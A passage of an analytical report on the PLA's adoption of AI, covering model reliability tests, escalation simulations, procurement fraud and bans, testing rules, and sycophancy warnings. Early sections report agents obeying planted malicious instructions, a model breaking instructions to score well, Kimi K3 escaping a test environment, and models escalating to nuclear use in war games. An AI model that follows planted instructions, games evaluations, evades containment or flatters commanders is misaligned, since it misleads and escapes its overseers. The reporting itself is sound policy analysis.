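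The evaluation measures capability, which is only part of reliability. A model that answers 90 per cent of science questions correctly may still change its answer when someone rewords the question. A staff officer would also give it incomplete and contradictory reports, which science exam questions do not contain. A weaker model that has passed thorough trials for a narrow task may be safer than a stronger one that has not, so being eight months behind is not in itself dangerous.

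Tests of how models respond to hostile instructions come closer to military conditions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions when built on DeepSeek's models than on American ones. CAISI had published that figure in September 2025, before V4 existed, so newer models may do better. An enemy could exploit this weakness by planting instructions in documents or messages that it expects the PLA's software to read.

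A model can also score well while breaking its instructions. The security company Irregular tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, and the model succeeded in some multistage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions to reach correct answers in separate evaluations. A buyer who looked only at the answers would have overestimated how well the model followed instructions.

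British and American government testers have also examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of how well a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. A model that does well on this test is more useful to an attacker, but the test does not show whether it will stay within the limits its operator sets. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a British testing environment. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI have described American models evading security controls and attacking outside websites, so the problem is not limited to Chinese developers.

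### Do the models recommend escalation?

How readily a model advises the use of force is one of the most important questions for a command system. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues simulated eight countries, all controlled by the same language model, and let each country choose among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack over 14 turns. All five models they tested, none of them Chinese, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

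Jensen and colleagues at CSIS, another Washington think tank, did include a Chinese model in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). They tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, some about military crises. Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but so did two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model from Meta. CSIS later reported a hawkish tendency in DeepSeek's V3 as well. A model's country of origin therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how cautious its advice will be.

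The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

These results are a reason for caution about relying on such models, but they do not predict what an army would do with them. The models were playing games with no real casualties, small changes to the instructions can alter their choices, and a commander can reject a decision support system's advice. Still, V3's over-aggressive target assignments in the Chinese tests are consistent with its results at CSIS, although choosing targets in a battle is a different task from advising a government in a crisis.

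### Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese military researchers also use American models. The Reuters review of July 2026, which AsiaOne carried, shows them using distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

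Other examples are closer to the battlefield. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video even without a communications link. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. This is evidence that researchers tested the model, not that it is in regular service.

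Distillation could make a military model more or less reliable. A small model running on a drone keeps working when jamming cuts the link to headquarters, but it can inherit mistakes from the larger model it was distilled from and handle unusual cases less well. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may also lose the larger model's safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often such models fail.

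To show that distillation affects reliability, researchers would have to compare a distilled model with one trained another way, on the same military task and under the same conditions. No such comparison appears to be public for any system in PLA service.

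## Shanxi 100 Trust and the policing of military suppliers

Shanxi 100 Trust had unusually good official credentials before the PLA banned it over falsified bids. The Jamestown Foundation describes it as the only wholly private company in *xinchuang*, a programme to replace foreign information technology with Chinese products. Its clearance for classified projects lets it compete with state-owned companies for military work. The firm also says that Xi Jinping has reviewed its products three times.

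100 Trust builds its computers mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips. Its state-owned customers include the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and several financial companies. Defence contracts seem to bring in a significant share of its revenue, so it had a lot to lose from a ban.

The procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force published the one-year ban on 8 February 2026. The ban also covers the company's legal representative, who formally acts on its behalf, and the agent who handled the bid. Sun does not say which documents the firm falsified.

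Falsified bidding materials can be about a military supplier's staff as well as its product. In bidding instructions from January 2025, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology said it would refuse bids from suppliers that didn't prove they had recently paid their representative's social insurance for three months in a row. Suppliers also had to compare their product with the technical requirements in a table, without simply copying the buyer's wording. A false insurance record might hide the fact that the representative works for someone else, but it wouldn't be much evidence of an unreliable product. A false table would be, because it might hide the fact that the product doesn't work.

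### Does speed tempt suppliers to lie?

Sun attributes the offence to how integrators compete. They all have access to the same DeepSeek models, so they compete to deliver a working system first, which favours small, technically skilled firms. But the PLA wants more of these systems than suppliers have shown they can provide, so an honest bidder may lose to one that exaggerates.

He also thinks American export controls have made these firms more dependent on Huawei's chips and on the government's goodwill, which they can earn by doing military work. The purge of senior officers has broken up many of the relationships that established suppliers relied on, which leaves more room for newcomers whose main advantage is speed.

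The argument only partly fits 100 Trust, because the defence contracts that Jamestown describes were for hardware. A server supplier presumably competes mostly on price, availability and specifications, and does less of the rapid software work that Sun has in mind.

Suppliers also falsify bids in trades where technology hardly matters. In 2026 Fujian province's finance department fined a security-guard company 54,000 yuan and barred it from government contracts for a year, according to the department's penalty decision. The company had submitted false insurance records and evidence of past work, and evaluators then recommended it for a contract, budgeted at 9 million yuan, to guard a vocational college. Competition on speed may still make lying more common. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often suppliers submit false bids in urgent and ordinary tenders.

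Sun overstates the role of private firms when he writes that they deliver most of China's military AI, since state-owned companies and research institutions still lead in CSET's contract data. But he is right that the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability, and his suggestion to track verified deliveries instead is a good one.

No public evidence shows that 100 Trust delivered a faulty system or that the PLA used one. A false bid could still lead to an unreliable product if it helped a firm without the staff or experience to do the work win the contract.

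### How the PLA punishes suppliers

According to SecurityWeek, the PLA puts suppliers on a private warning list over early concerns, on a suspension list for confirmed but limited violations, and on a public blacklist for serious offences, which can mean a lifetime ban. The one-year ban on 100 Trust looks like a suspension.

*Zero Tolerance in Military Hospital Procurement* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2026) explains the procedure from the point of view of lawyers who have represented suppliers. A company has seven working days to answer an accusation. If it loses, it has 30 days to request a review by the military's own procurement authorities. It has no clear way to challenge the penalty in court, and there are no public reports of a supplier suing the military. Nobody outside the armed forces checks the evidence, so a ban is weaker proof of wrongdoing than an independent court's judgment.

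After a ban of less than three years, a supplier can apply to return. It must pay a bond of 1 to 2 per cent of the project's estimated budget, with a minimum of 100,000 yuan and a maximum of 2 million. If it doesn't pay within six months, the ban becomes permanent, and if it is banned again within three years, it loses the bond. Under these rules, 100 Trust could apply from February 2027.

Sun warns that the owner of a small firm under American sanctions can close it and register a new one with the same staff. The PLA's rules make this harder, because a ban on a company also restricts other companies run by its legal representative or controlling shareholder. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the PLA banned a company's legal representative six years after the company had dissolved. However, an owner could still register the new company in someone else's name.

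A one-year ban may be too weak to deter much cheating. For a hypothetical firm that makes 5 million yuan a year in profit from military sales and expects the PLA to catch one false bid in five, the expected cost of a false bid is about 1 million yuan. The firm gains by lying if doing so adds more than that to its expected profit. If the penalty were a lifetime ban, and the firm valued all its future military business at 50 million yuan, the expected cost would be 10 million.

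### Other banned suppliers

Other technology companies have fared worse than 100 Trust. Natto Thoughts, a cyber threat research group, compiled the 21 bidding cases mentioned earlier, which involved Chinese cybersecurity vendors between 2021 and 2026. SecurityWeek reports that in 2024 the PLA suspended Beijing TopSec from some branches for three years over alleged collusive bidding for an Army contract. It then extended the suspension to all branches, and in January 2026, after a two-year investigation, it banned the company for life. The penalties against Venustech began in August 2024 with one subsidiary and one regional command, and by April 2026 they also covered the parent company.

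Natto's researchers think commercial pressure contributed to the misconduct. Venustech, for instance, had reported that security budgets were weakening and demand was shifting towards AI. A company with falling sales needs each contract more, which is a simpler link between profit and misconduct than the one Sun proposes. But the researchers also name Westone, a cybersecurity company that belongs to the state-owned conglomerate CETC.

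State universities have also received bans. In November 2025 the PLA's Central Theater Command punished four of them for allegedly manipulating bids and passing improper benefits, according to NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025). NTD is a broadcaster critical of the Communist Party, and its report relies on notices from the PLA's procurement website. The projects involved simulation software and algorithms for linking intelligence data. One of the four, Beijing Jiaotong University, won a PLA contract for software to analyse uncertainty in learning systems.

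| Supplier | Type | Alleged offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanxi 100 Trust | Private firm | Falsified bid papers | One-year ban |
| Beijing TopSec | Cybersecurity company | Collusive bidding | Lifetime ban |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | State university | Bid manipulation, improper benefits | Permanent ban |
| Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University | State universities | Bid manipulation, improper benefits | Three-year bans |
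| Beijing Jiaotong University | State university | Bid manipulation, improper benefits | Two-year ban |
| Sichuang Electronics | Subsidiary of CETC | Failure to fulfil a contract | Suspension from January 2026 |

In August 2024, the Rocket Force had already banned three other public universities for three years over alleged collusion. They included Xi'an Technological University, the home of the DeepSeek-based system for assessing battlefield scenarios. These universities have no shareholders, though their departments compete for research money, so suppliers evidently can have a reason to rig bids even without private owners.

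These cases can't show whether private firms cheat more often than state bodies. Private firms make up most of the PLA's known AI suppliers, so they would probably receive most of the bans even if they were as honest as the other suppliers.

Sichuang's case is the only one in the table about a supplier's conduct after winning a contract. The company was preparing an appeal, according to GMT8 Press' *Sichuang Electronic* (2026). Failure to fulfil a contract could mean late delivery, missing goods or equipment that didn't work, so even this suspension may be unrelated to reliability.

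Such cases are rare among medical suppliers too. Of the 56 suspensions of healthcare companies from military procurement that Li and colleagues counted, about 20 were for bid-rigging, five for false documents and two for failing to fulfil a contract.

One explanation is that most products work, and another is that false paperwork is much easier to detect than faulty products. In the Fujian case, officials confirmed the fraud by asking the tax office about the insurance payments and a school about the company's past work. To find a fault in target-recognition software, they would need a realistic trial and people who could interpret the results. A military could therefore become very good at catching dishonest bidders and still be poor at finding faulty software.

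### Effective policing or widespread fraud?

A large number of bans could mean that the PLA is good at catching fraud, or that fraud is common among its suppliers. Suppose it bans 50 of its 1,000 suppliers. It would have caught most of the cheaters if 60 suppliers cheated, but only a tenth of them if 500 did.

The timing of the bans suggests that enforcement has become stricter. Of the 56 healthcare suspensions, 35 came in 2025 and 18 in the first few months of 2026. Cheating is unlikely to have increased that suddenly. The Cyberspace Force, which the PLA created in 2024, was responsible for six of the cases Natto reviewed.

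But the Rocket Force's record suggests that misconduct went unpunished for years. Wei's *China's rocket force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation* reports that in late August and early September 2025 the force banned 116 suppliers and 74 of the experts who evaluate bids, for violations going back to 2016. A supplier that cheated in 2016 could have completed several contracts before anyone stopped it.

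The bans on evaluators are especially worrying because these experts are supposed to notice when a supplier exaggerates. At least one lost his position for errors in reviewing a project, which may have been due to incompetence. If a supplier can bribe an evaluator, or the evaluator doesn't understand the product, a false technical claim has a good chance of being accepted.

The PLA also depends heavily on informants. In August 2026 it asked suppliers and military personnel to report suspected violations in the Rocket Force by 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *China renews scrutiny of military procurement with call for tips*. Losing bidders are well placed to notice collusion and have a reason to report it, but they are much less likely to know if the winner's software fails in bad weather.

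The PLA could estimate how much fraud it misses by having two teams check the same bids independently. Suppose one team finds 20 false bids and the other finds 15, with five on both lists. The second team has caught a quarter of the first team's cases. If it caught a quarter of all the false bids, there are about 60 in total, and the two teams together have found half of them. The true number could be higher, because some frauds are hard for any team to find.

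Outsiders would learn a lot from random audit results, or from the usual delay between an offence and its punishment. The most useful evidence on safety would come from retesting products that banned suppliers had already delivered. If those products failed more often than other suppliers' products, the PLA could treat a false bid as a warning about reliability.

Without such evidence, the most likely explanation is that bidding fraud was common for years and the PLA has recently begun to punish more of it. Public records of the bans may also be getting harder to find. Within three days of the November 2025 bans, the notices about the universities had disappeared from the procurement site's main list, although NTD could still find individual ones by searching.

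### Corruption in state-owned arms makers

The largest sums involve the state sector. In March 2026 a court gave Tan Ruisong, former head of the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC, a suspended death sentence. Caixin Global's *Former head of China defense giant AVIC gets suspended death sentence* (2026) reports that he took more than 613 million yuan (about $85 million) in bribes between 1998 and 2024. By comparison, the defence contracts that Jamestown attributes to 100 Trust were worth tens of millions of yuan.

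Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) explain in *PLA Watch #18* that Tan used project contracts, restructuring and appointments for private gain. They argue that close links between arms makers and financial markets give senior officials opportunities to profit from research, procurement and exports. A buyer can still reject a private firm's falsified bid, but officials who control both the money and the approvals can protect a bad project for years.

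Corruption has also reached the bodies that oversee suppliers. In 2023 the PLA's Equipment Development Department asked the public to report favouritism, collusion and other violations dating back to 2017, according to AFP's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe* (2023). Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, later became defence minister. Gunnell's *Corruption and PLA Generals* discusses the bribery verdicts that Li and another former minister received in May 2026.

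Another court jailed a former deputy head of the civilian defence industry regulator for ten years, according to The Standard's *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft*. He had illegally taken more than 55 million yuan and used his positions, including director of a centre that reviewed military projects, to help people get approvals and investments. An honest reviewer might have stopped a weak project during review, but the reported offences don't include falsifying a test or approving a defective weapon.

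Evidence that corruption has damaged weapons is harder to find. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence assessments that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some silo lids didn't work properly. Outsiders can't check the assessments, and the claim about water is puzzling because China's newer silo-based missiles use solid fuel. If the assessments are even partly right, corruption has caused serious faults in nuclear forces that private AI companies did not build.

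Investigations have had a clearer effect on deliveries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that arms revenue at China's largest defence companies fell by about 10 per cent in 2024, to $88.3 billion, according to NTD's *Battlefield Failures and Internal Purges Put China’s Defense Industry Under Pressure*. Norinco's fell by 31 per cent. The institute partly blamed delays to major contracts after corruption investigations, so the crackdown has probably slowed the arrival of some state-built equipment. It could also have created openings for private suppliers, as Sun suggests. Comparing private firms' share of AI contracts before and after the investigations began would help to test that.

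Arms makers may also lose some of their best engineers to the crackdown. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three defence specialists from its public list of members, including experts in radar and missile guidance. Two days later, the profile of the J-20 fighter's chief designer disappeared from another academy's website. Morris and colleagues think targeted investigations could improve coordination, but warn that a broad or prolonged crackdown could drive out the expertise needed to build complex weapons. Experienced designers are often best able to spot a fault before a weapon reaches its users.

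## What Chinese military writers say about testing, and the political pressure for speed

Chinese defence experts have complained in print that the PLA lacks good ways to test AI weapons. Sam Bresnick collected many of these complaints in a 2024 study for CSET. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI, published from 2020 to 2022, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding it. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 were mostly by writers who gave no affiliation.

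Bresnick started the project partly because people in Washington kept telling him that China would cut corners on testing to catch up. In the interview *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), he says he could not get them to cite official documents or authoritative scholarship. They could still be right, since a military that skimped on testing would be unlikely to say so publicly.

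### Why AI weapons are hard to test

These experts say the PLA lacks shared standards for how to test AI weapons and what counts as passing. Without such standards, two drone makers can test similar products in different ways and both report success, and the buyer can't compare the results. The experts also complain that developers build combat systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", so equipment from different makers may not work together.

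Some authors point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation. If a drone's performance depended on only ten conditions, such as wind, light and jamming, and each had three levels, there would be 59,049 combinations. Testing each one once, at ten flights a day, would take about 16 years. Testers therefore have to choose the situations that matter most, and in a war the enemy will look for the ones they left out.

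The experts also worry about the cost of tests and about accidents during them. They consider simulation, an obvious alternative, slow and expensive too. A simulator also needs realistic data, which China largely lacks because it has not fought a major war for more than four decades. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than combat, so software trained on them may behave differently in battle. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy write that some of the PLA's data remains on paper, which makes it less accurate and harder to share.

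The writers also often complain that people can't explain how machine-learning systems reach their decisions. If testers can't tell whether software recognised a tank by its gun or by the muddy field around it, they can't predict whether the software will recognise a tank in a town. Several authors fear losing control of such systems, which could escalate a crisis. Others warn that AI cannot tell combatants from civilians.

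Chinese military writers propose standard datasets for testing AI missiles and special sites for testing unmanned equipment. Some want everyone involved, from device manufacturers to the troops, to test each part thoroughly before linking the parts together. For example, a drone that flew well alone would then have to pass again as part of a swarm. Others recommend working with commercial data-processing firms to improve training data, so they see private companies as part of the solution.

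The articles are much better evidence of what specialists worried about than of what the PLA did. Many of the writers had no access to secret programmes, and those who did could hardly discuss them. Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of existing weaknesses, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but researchers may also recommend a new test site because they hope to run it.

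The study also cannot show how common these worries were. The other 71 articles did not discuss such obstacles, and Bresnick found all 130 with search terms that included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which probably favoured authors interested in danger. Censorship would have had the opposite effect. The articles also date from before the PLA began buying tools based on DeepSeek's models, so they are mostly about earlier kinds of AI. They do show that Chinese experts understood the main testing problems by 2022, so ignorance is a poor explanation for any hasty deployment since then.

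### What the PLA's rules require

The PLA has formal regulations on testing and assessing military equipment, which took effect on 10 February 2022. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) describes their 56 articles as the fundamental rule for this work. The Indian newspaper Business Standard adds that they stress combat-oriented tests throughout the equipment's life and refer to "intelligentisation", the Chinese term for bringing AI into the armed forces. Continued testing is especially important for AI because an update can change how software behaves after it has passed its first trials.

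Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told South China Morning Post reporter Chan that the regulations were mainly meant to give the PLA the final decision, since it uses the weapons. That should help if manufacturers had too much say over whether their own products were ready. But the PLA also needs testers who understand the products, and the military representatives at its suppliers often lack technical expertise.

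Interim rules on supervising equipment contracts followed in March 2022, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment procurement contracts* (2022). A newer military standard, GJB 3677B-2023, covers how military representatives inspect and accept equipment the PLA has ordered or had repaired. The army's bureau of military representatives in Chongqing drafted it to replace several older standards, the earliest from 1997. Its scope statement does not distinguish between private and state-owned suppliers, which fits Xinmin Weekly's claim that both face the same acceptance checks.

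The standard relies on seven other military standards and guides, which cover subjects such as batch quality control, statistical methods and contract supervision. None of their titles mentions software or AI. Checking a sample from each batch works well for radios, because if an inspector tests 20 out of 500 and all of them work, most of the others probably work too. But copies of a program are identical, so if one mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, the other 499 will make the same mistake. A software inspector has to test the program in a sample of situations instead, and choosing a good sample is much harder than it is with radios.

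The PLA keeps many of its rules secret, so other standards may deal with this. Xinhua reported that the regulations on equipment research that took effect in 2025 also cover quality control and acceptance. But the public summaries do not include a required number of trials for an AI system, a maximum error rate or a rule on retesting after an update. The American directive on autonomous weapons is public, so outsiders can at least compare the Pentagon's conduct with its own requirements.

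It is also unclear who is responsible for a failure. In August 2025, researchers from the Joint Staff, the part of the high command that plans operations, published an article on the uses and pitfalls of military AI. As Colville reports in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, they asked whether the operator, the developer or the state should be responsible if AI contributes to civilian deaths or war crimes. If the PLA has no settled answer, a private supplier has less reason to expect a penalty, and so less reason to pay for long tests.

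### Who makes the final decision

Chinese military leaders often offer a different safeguard by promising that a human commander will always make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted the articles in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a commander. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

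Over the same period, the number of articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The promise appeared in 4.7 per cent of them in 2018 and 6.1 per cent in 2025. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the promise probably appeared more often mainly because the newspaper wrote more about the subject. Still, the newspaper has kept printing the promise as enthusiasm for AI has grown.

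Lim started with more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. Lim then searched for combinations of words and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Because nobody sorted the articles by hand, the search could count an article that merely describes American policy, or miss one that makes the promise in unusual words. If English-derived phrases like "human-in-the-loop" became more fashionable in China after 2018, part of the rise could reflect a change in vocabulary.

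PLA Daily publishes only what officials approve, so the counts show what the PLA is willing to promise in public. Lim acknowledges that they cannot show what officers believe. They also don't show whether commanders actually check the software's advice.

The newspaper has also printed much bolder ideas. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed about 370 of its military theory articles from 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI. The writers recognised that weapons could escape control, that biased data could cause malfunctions and that a crisis could move too fast for politicians. But some expected AI to progress from answering questions about past wars to drafting whole battle plans, and eventually to dominating battlefield decisions.

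Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, thinks the PLA understands the dangers and is betting on AI anyway. One argument he describes is that new kinds of warfare will make many of today's problems irrelevant, just as the motor car ended London's problem with horse manure. This helps explain why an officer who knows the risks might still want the technology soon, but it is a poor argument for skipping a test, because the PLA would have to use today's software in the meantime.

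Software still needs testing when a commander stays in charge. A commander who has 30 seconds to approve a target cannot investigate how the software chose it. He needs to know beforehand how often it is wrong and in what conditions, and he can learn that only from tests or a long record of use.

### Software that agrees with the commander

In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to give users the answers they want, even when the users are plainly wrong. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" as the military came to rely more on automated systems. A model might distort its assessment to support a plan the commander had already chosen, and leave out the alternatives.

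PLA Daily attributed the problem partly to the use of human feedback in training. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A company that wants civilian customers to enjoy its chatbot has some reason to make it agreeable, and a command tool built on the same model may inherit that fault. Commercial incentives could in this way make a military product less reliable even if no tests were skipped. However, a state-owned developer that used the same training method would have the same problem.

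AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian report, gives more detail on the remedies the newspaper also proposed. Before deployment, models should be specifically trained not to flatter and tested on whether they stick to the facts under pressure. When they advise on command decisions or intelligence, they should also present their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions and other possible scenarios. The newspaper wanted checks by several models, war games against an opponent and human oversight to become standard.

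An evaluator could run a basic test for flattery by giving a model the same intelligence reports twice, saying the first time that the commander expects an attack from the north and the second time that he expects one from the south. The model fails if its forecast changes with the commander's opinion. Such tests would be cheap, and a small firm could run thousands in a day, so cost would be a weak excuse for leaving them out.

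These proposals are advice in a newspaper, and there is no public evidence that the PLA has made them compulsory. They do show that the PLA allows public discussion of a specific fault in software it wants to use. Liu also reports the newspaper's claim that generative AI is rapidly entering command, intelligence and war-gaming, but the claim is too general to establish which systems have reached regular service.

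Other articles suggest that some troops are slow to use new technology. In May 2026, PLA Daily complained that some units distrusted new equipment or had not studied how it worked, while others stored it like treasure, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*. The article was about new weapons in general, including unmanned and intelligent systems, and did not say how many units were affected. It urged commanders to use the equipment boldly and train harder with it. Harder training would reveal faults, but an officer under pressure to look bold may be reluctant to report them.

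### Pressure from the leadership

Much of the pressure for speed comes from China's leaders. Xi has set the PLA a modernisation goal for 2027, the centenary of its founding. At the Party congress in 2022 he called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and the current five-year plan also includes a promise to fast-track them. The 2027 goal emphasises the ability of different services to fight together, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Software that combines reports from ships, aircraft and ground troops is an obvious way to show progress towards that goal, though it is not specifically a deadline for AI.

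Foreign wars add to the pressure for speed. In April 2026, PLA Daily wrote that the US-Iran conflict showed the shift to AI in combat was unavoidable, according to *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢* on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網. Chieh Chung, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence think tank, told the site that the PLA had tested command tools based on large language models in battalion-level units early that year. The PLA hoped a mature version could act as an AI chief of staff for front-line commanders. If Chieh is right, the PLA was testing these tools before putting them into regular service.

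*China's AI Arsenal* warns that the leadership may also want AI to make up for inexperienced officers. It suggests that China's leaders do not fully trust the military chain of command, which would give them a reason to rush even if every supplier were state-owned.

The shortage of experienced commanders has worsened since the essay was researched. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. The commission normally has seven members, but in August 2026 it had only two: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

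The purge goes far beyond the commission. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* counts more than 100 senior officers who have lost their posts or disappeared from public view since 2022. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones.

The Jamestown Foundation supports the theory that Zhang Youxia was removed because he disagreed with Xi about how to develop the military. Joint training under Zhang had lagged behind expectations, which looked like defiance of Xi's orders. Lim mentions a similar theory, that Zhang and Liu thought the military could not develop real joint combat ability on a political timetable, but says the reasons for their removal remain uncertain. If the theory is right, other officers have learned that asking for more time can end a career, and an officer who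 wants six more months to test a targeting program might not ask.

### Does tight political control slow unreliable AI?

A party that prizes control has good reasons to be careful with AI. An autonomous weapon that attacks without permission could start a war the leadership doesn't want, and a system nobody can explain is hard to supervise. The purges may add to this caution, because an officer who fears an investigation has little to gain from being the first to approve a risky system. The article by Joint Staff researchers that Colville summarises also describes a "trust crisis" over opaque AI and resistance to AI within a traditional military. All of this would delay good systems as well as bad ones.

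Vacant posts can have the same effect. According to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, the purges have probably set back military modernisation because key positions are empty or held by less experienced officers. A new weapon may have to wait if nobody has the authority to approve it.

But a leader who distrusts his officers may prefer to rely on software because it cannot plot against him. Horowitz expects some autocrats to accept more risk from AI for this reason. The people who judge the software may also become less capable. Another Jamestown Foundation article argues that Xi is likely to choose loyalty over professional skill when he cannot find officers with both. Saunders (2026) notes in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that many analysts assume a tacit bargain in which the Party allows the PLA some autonomy. Professional officers with less autonomy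 will find it harder to insist on another round of tests.

Fear can also make tests less reliable. Lim cites the analyst Rob Pierce's prediction that officers who fear visible failure will script their exercises and exaggerate their readiness. In new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission warned units not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results.

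False reports do the most damage to software that depends on them. Suppose 60 of an army's 100 units are ready to fight, and another 20 falsely report that they are. A program trained on the reports will count 80 units as ready. If testers use the same reports to check its answers, it will score 100 per cent while being wrong about a fifth of the army. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the error. Someone would have to visit the units, and officers who had lied would have good reason to prevent that.

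Lim expects this problem to be worst in decision support systems that use reports on readiness, supplies or staff. Software that recognises ships or vehicles is trained mostly on sensor data, so a false readiness report has little effect on it. This matters because decision support is also where the leadership seems most eager to make up for weak officers.

PLA Daily often discusses bad data but does not blame the purges for it. Lim found about 340 articles that linked AI to data quality or related subjects. The yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. One article warned that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. But none of the roughly 57,000 articles Lim examined connected the purges to false reports and, through them, to worse AI.

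Military writers may be silent because they have not noticed the connection, or because they cannot publish it without in effect blaming Xi. Lim argues that the PLA cannot correct a problem through its own press if nobody is allowed to mention it there. Officers could still discuss it in classified papers or closed meetings, but the fear that leads to false reports would probably inhibit them there too.

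Tight political control probably slows the deployment of autonomous weapons and speeds up the deployment of decision support software. With decision support software, a commander still formally makes the decision, so the software does not threaten the Party's authority as an autonomous weapon does. It can therefore satisfy a leadership that wants both control and quick progress. But political control is mainly about who gives the orders, so software can meet its demands and still produce bad recommendations. These effects on speed are inferred from the incentives, because the PLA does not publish when systems enter service.

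Political pressure can also strengthen the commercial incentive to cut tests. When leaders demand quick results, buyers favour speed, and suppliers have more to gain from finishing early. In the hypothetical competition between two firms, the penalty needed to make long testing worthwhile was much larger when the buyer favoured the faster firm.

State-owned suppliers face the same demand for speed. If political pressure were the main cause of hasty work, they would skip about as many tests as private firms with the same deadline. If private firms skipped many more, ownership or competition would be a better explanation. The PLA could check this in its acceptance records, but outsiders can only compare the products they can see.

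## Robot dogs from private firms and armed drones from state firms

Robot dogs and armed drones allow a rough comparison of China's private and state manufacturers, because outsiders can see some of this hardware on state television or in other countries' air forces. Unitree Robotics, a private company in Hangzhou, makes robot dogs that have carried rifles in Chinese military drills. State-owned companies make most of China's exported armed drones, and foreign buyers have revealed far more about those drones' breakdowns than the PLA has about its own equipment.

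### Who armed the robot dogs?

In May 2024 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. According to CNN (2024), a remote operator made it walk, hop and lie down, and in one drill it led infantry into a simulated building. Unitree's name was clearly visible on the dog, which looked like a consumer product with an ordinary rifle bolted on top, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*.

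A person was steering the dog, but it is less clear who controlled the rifle. A soldier in the video said the dog could identify the enemy and "strike the target", which could mean that either the software or an operator using the dog's camera picks the target. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the lighter of two dogs at the exercise can plan routes and avoid obstacles autonomously, but there is no good public evidence that either dog's software decided when to fire.

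The footage doesn't show who attached the rifle either. Buyers can arm a Unitree robot without the company's help. In November 2023 US Marines tested one with a rocket launcher, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks. In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of a military training exercise with two Unitree dogs, one carrying a rifle and the other firing a rocket across an athletics field. Chinese state media said students, teachers and a military training team had developed the demonstration together.

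Whoever adds a weapon to a robot dog needs to test the two together. A dog that keeps its balance on stairs may lose it when a rifle mounted on its back recoils, and ordinary customers would never discover that fault. The dog's maker is then in much the same position as DeepSeek when an integrator adapts its models.

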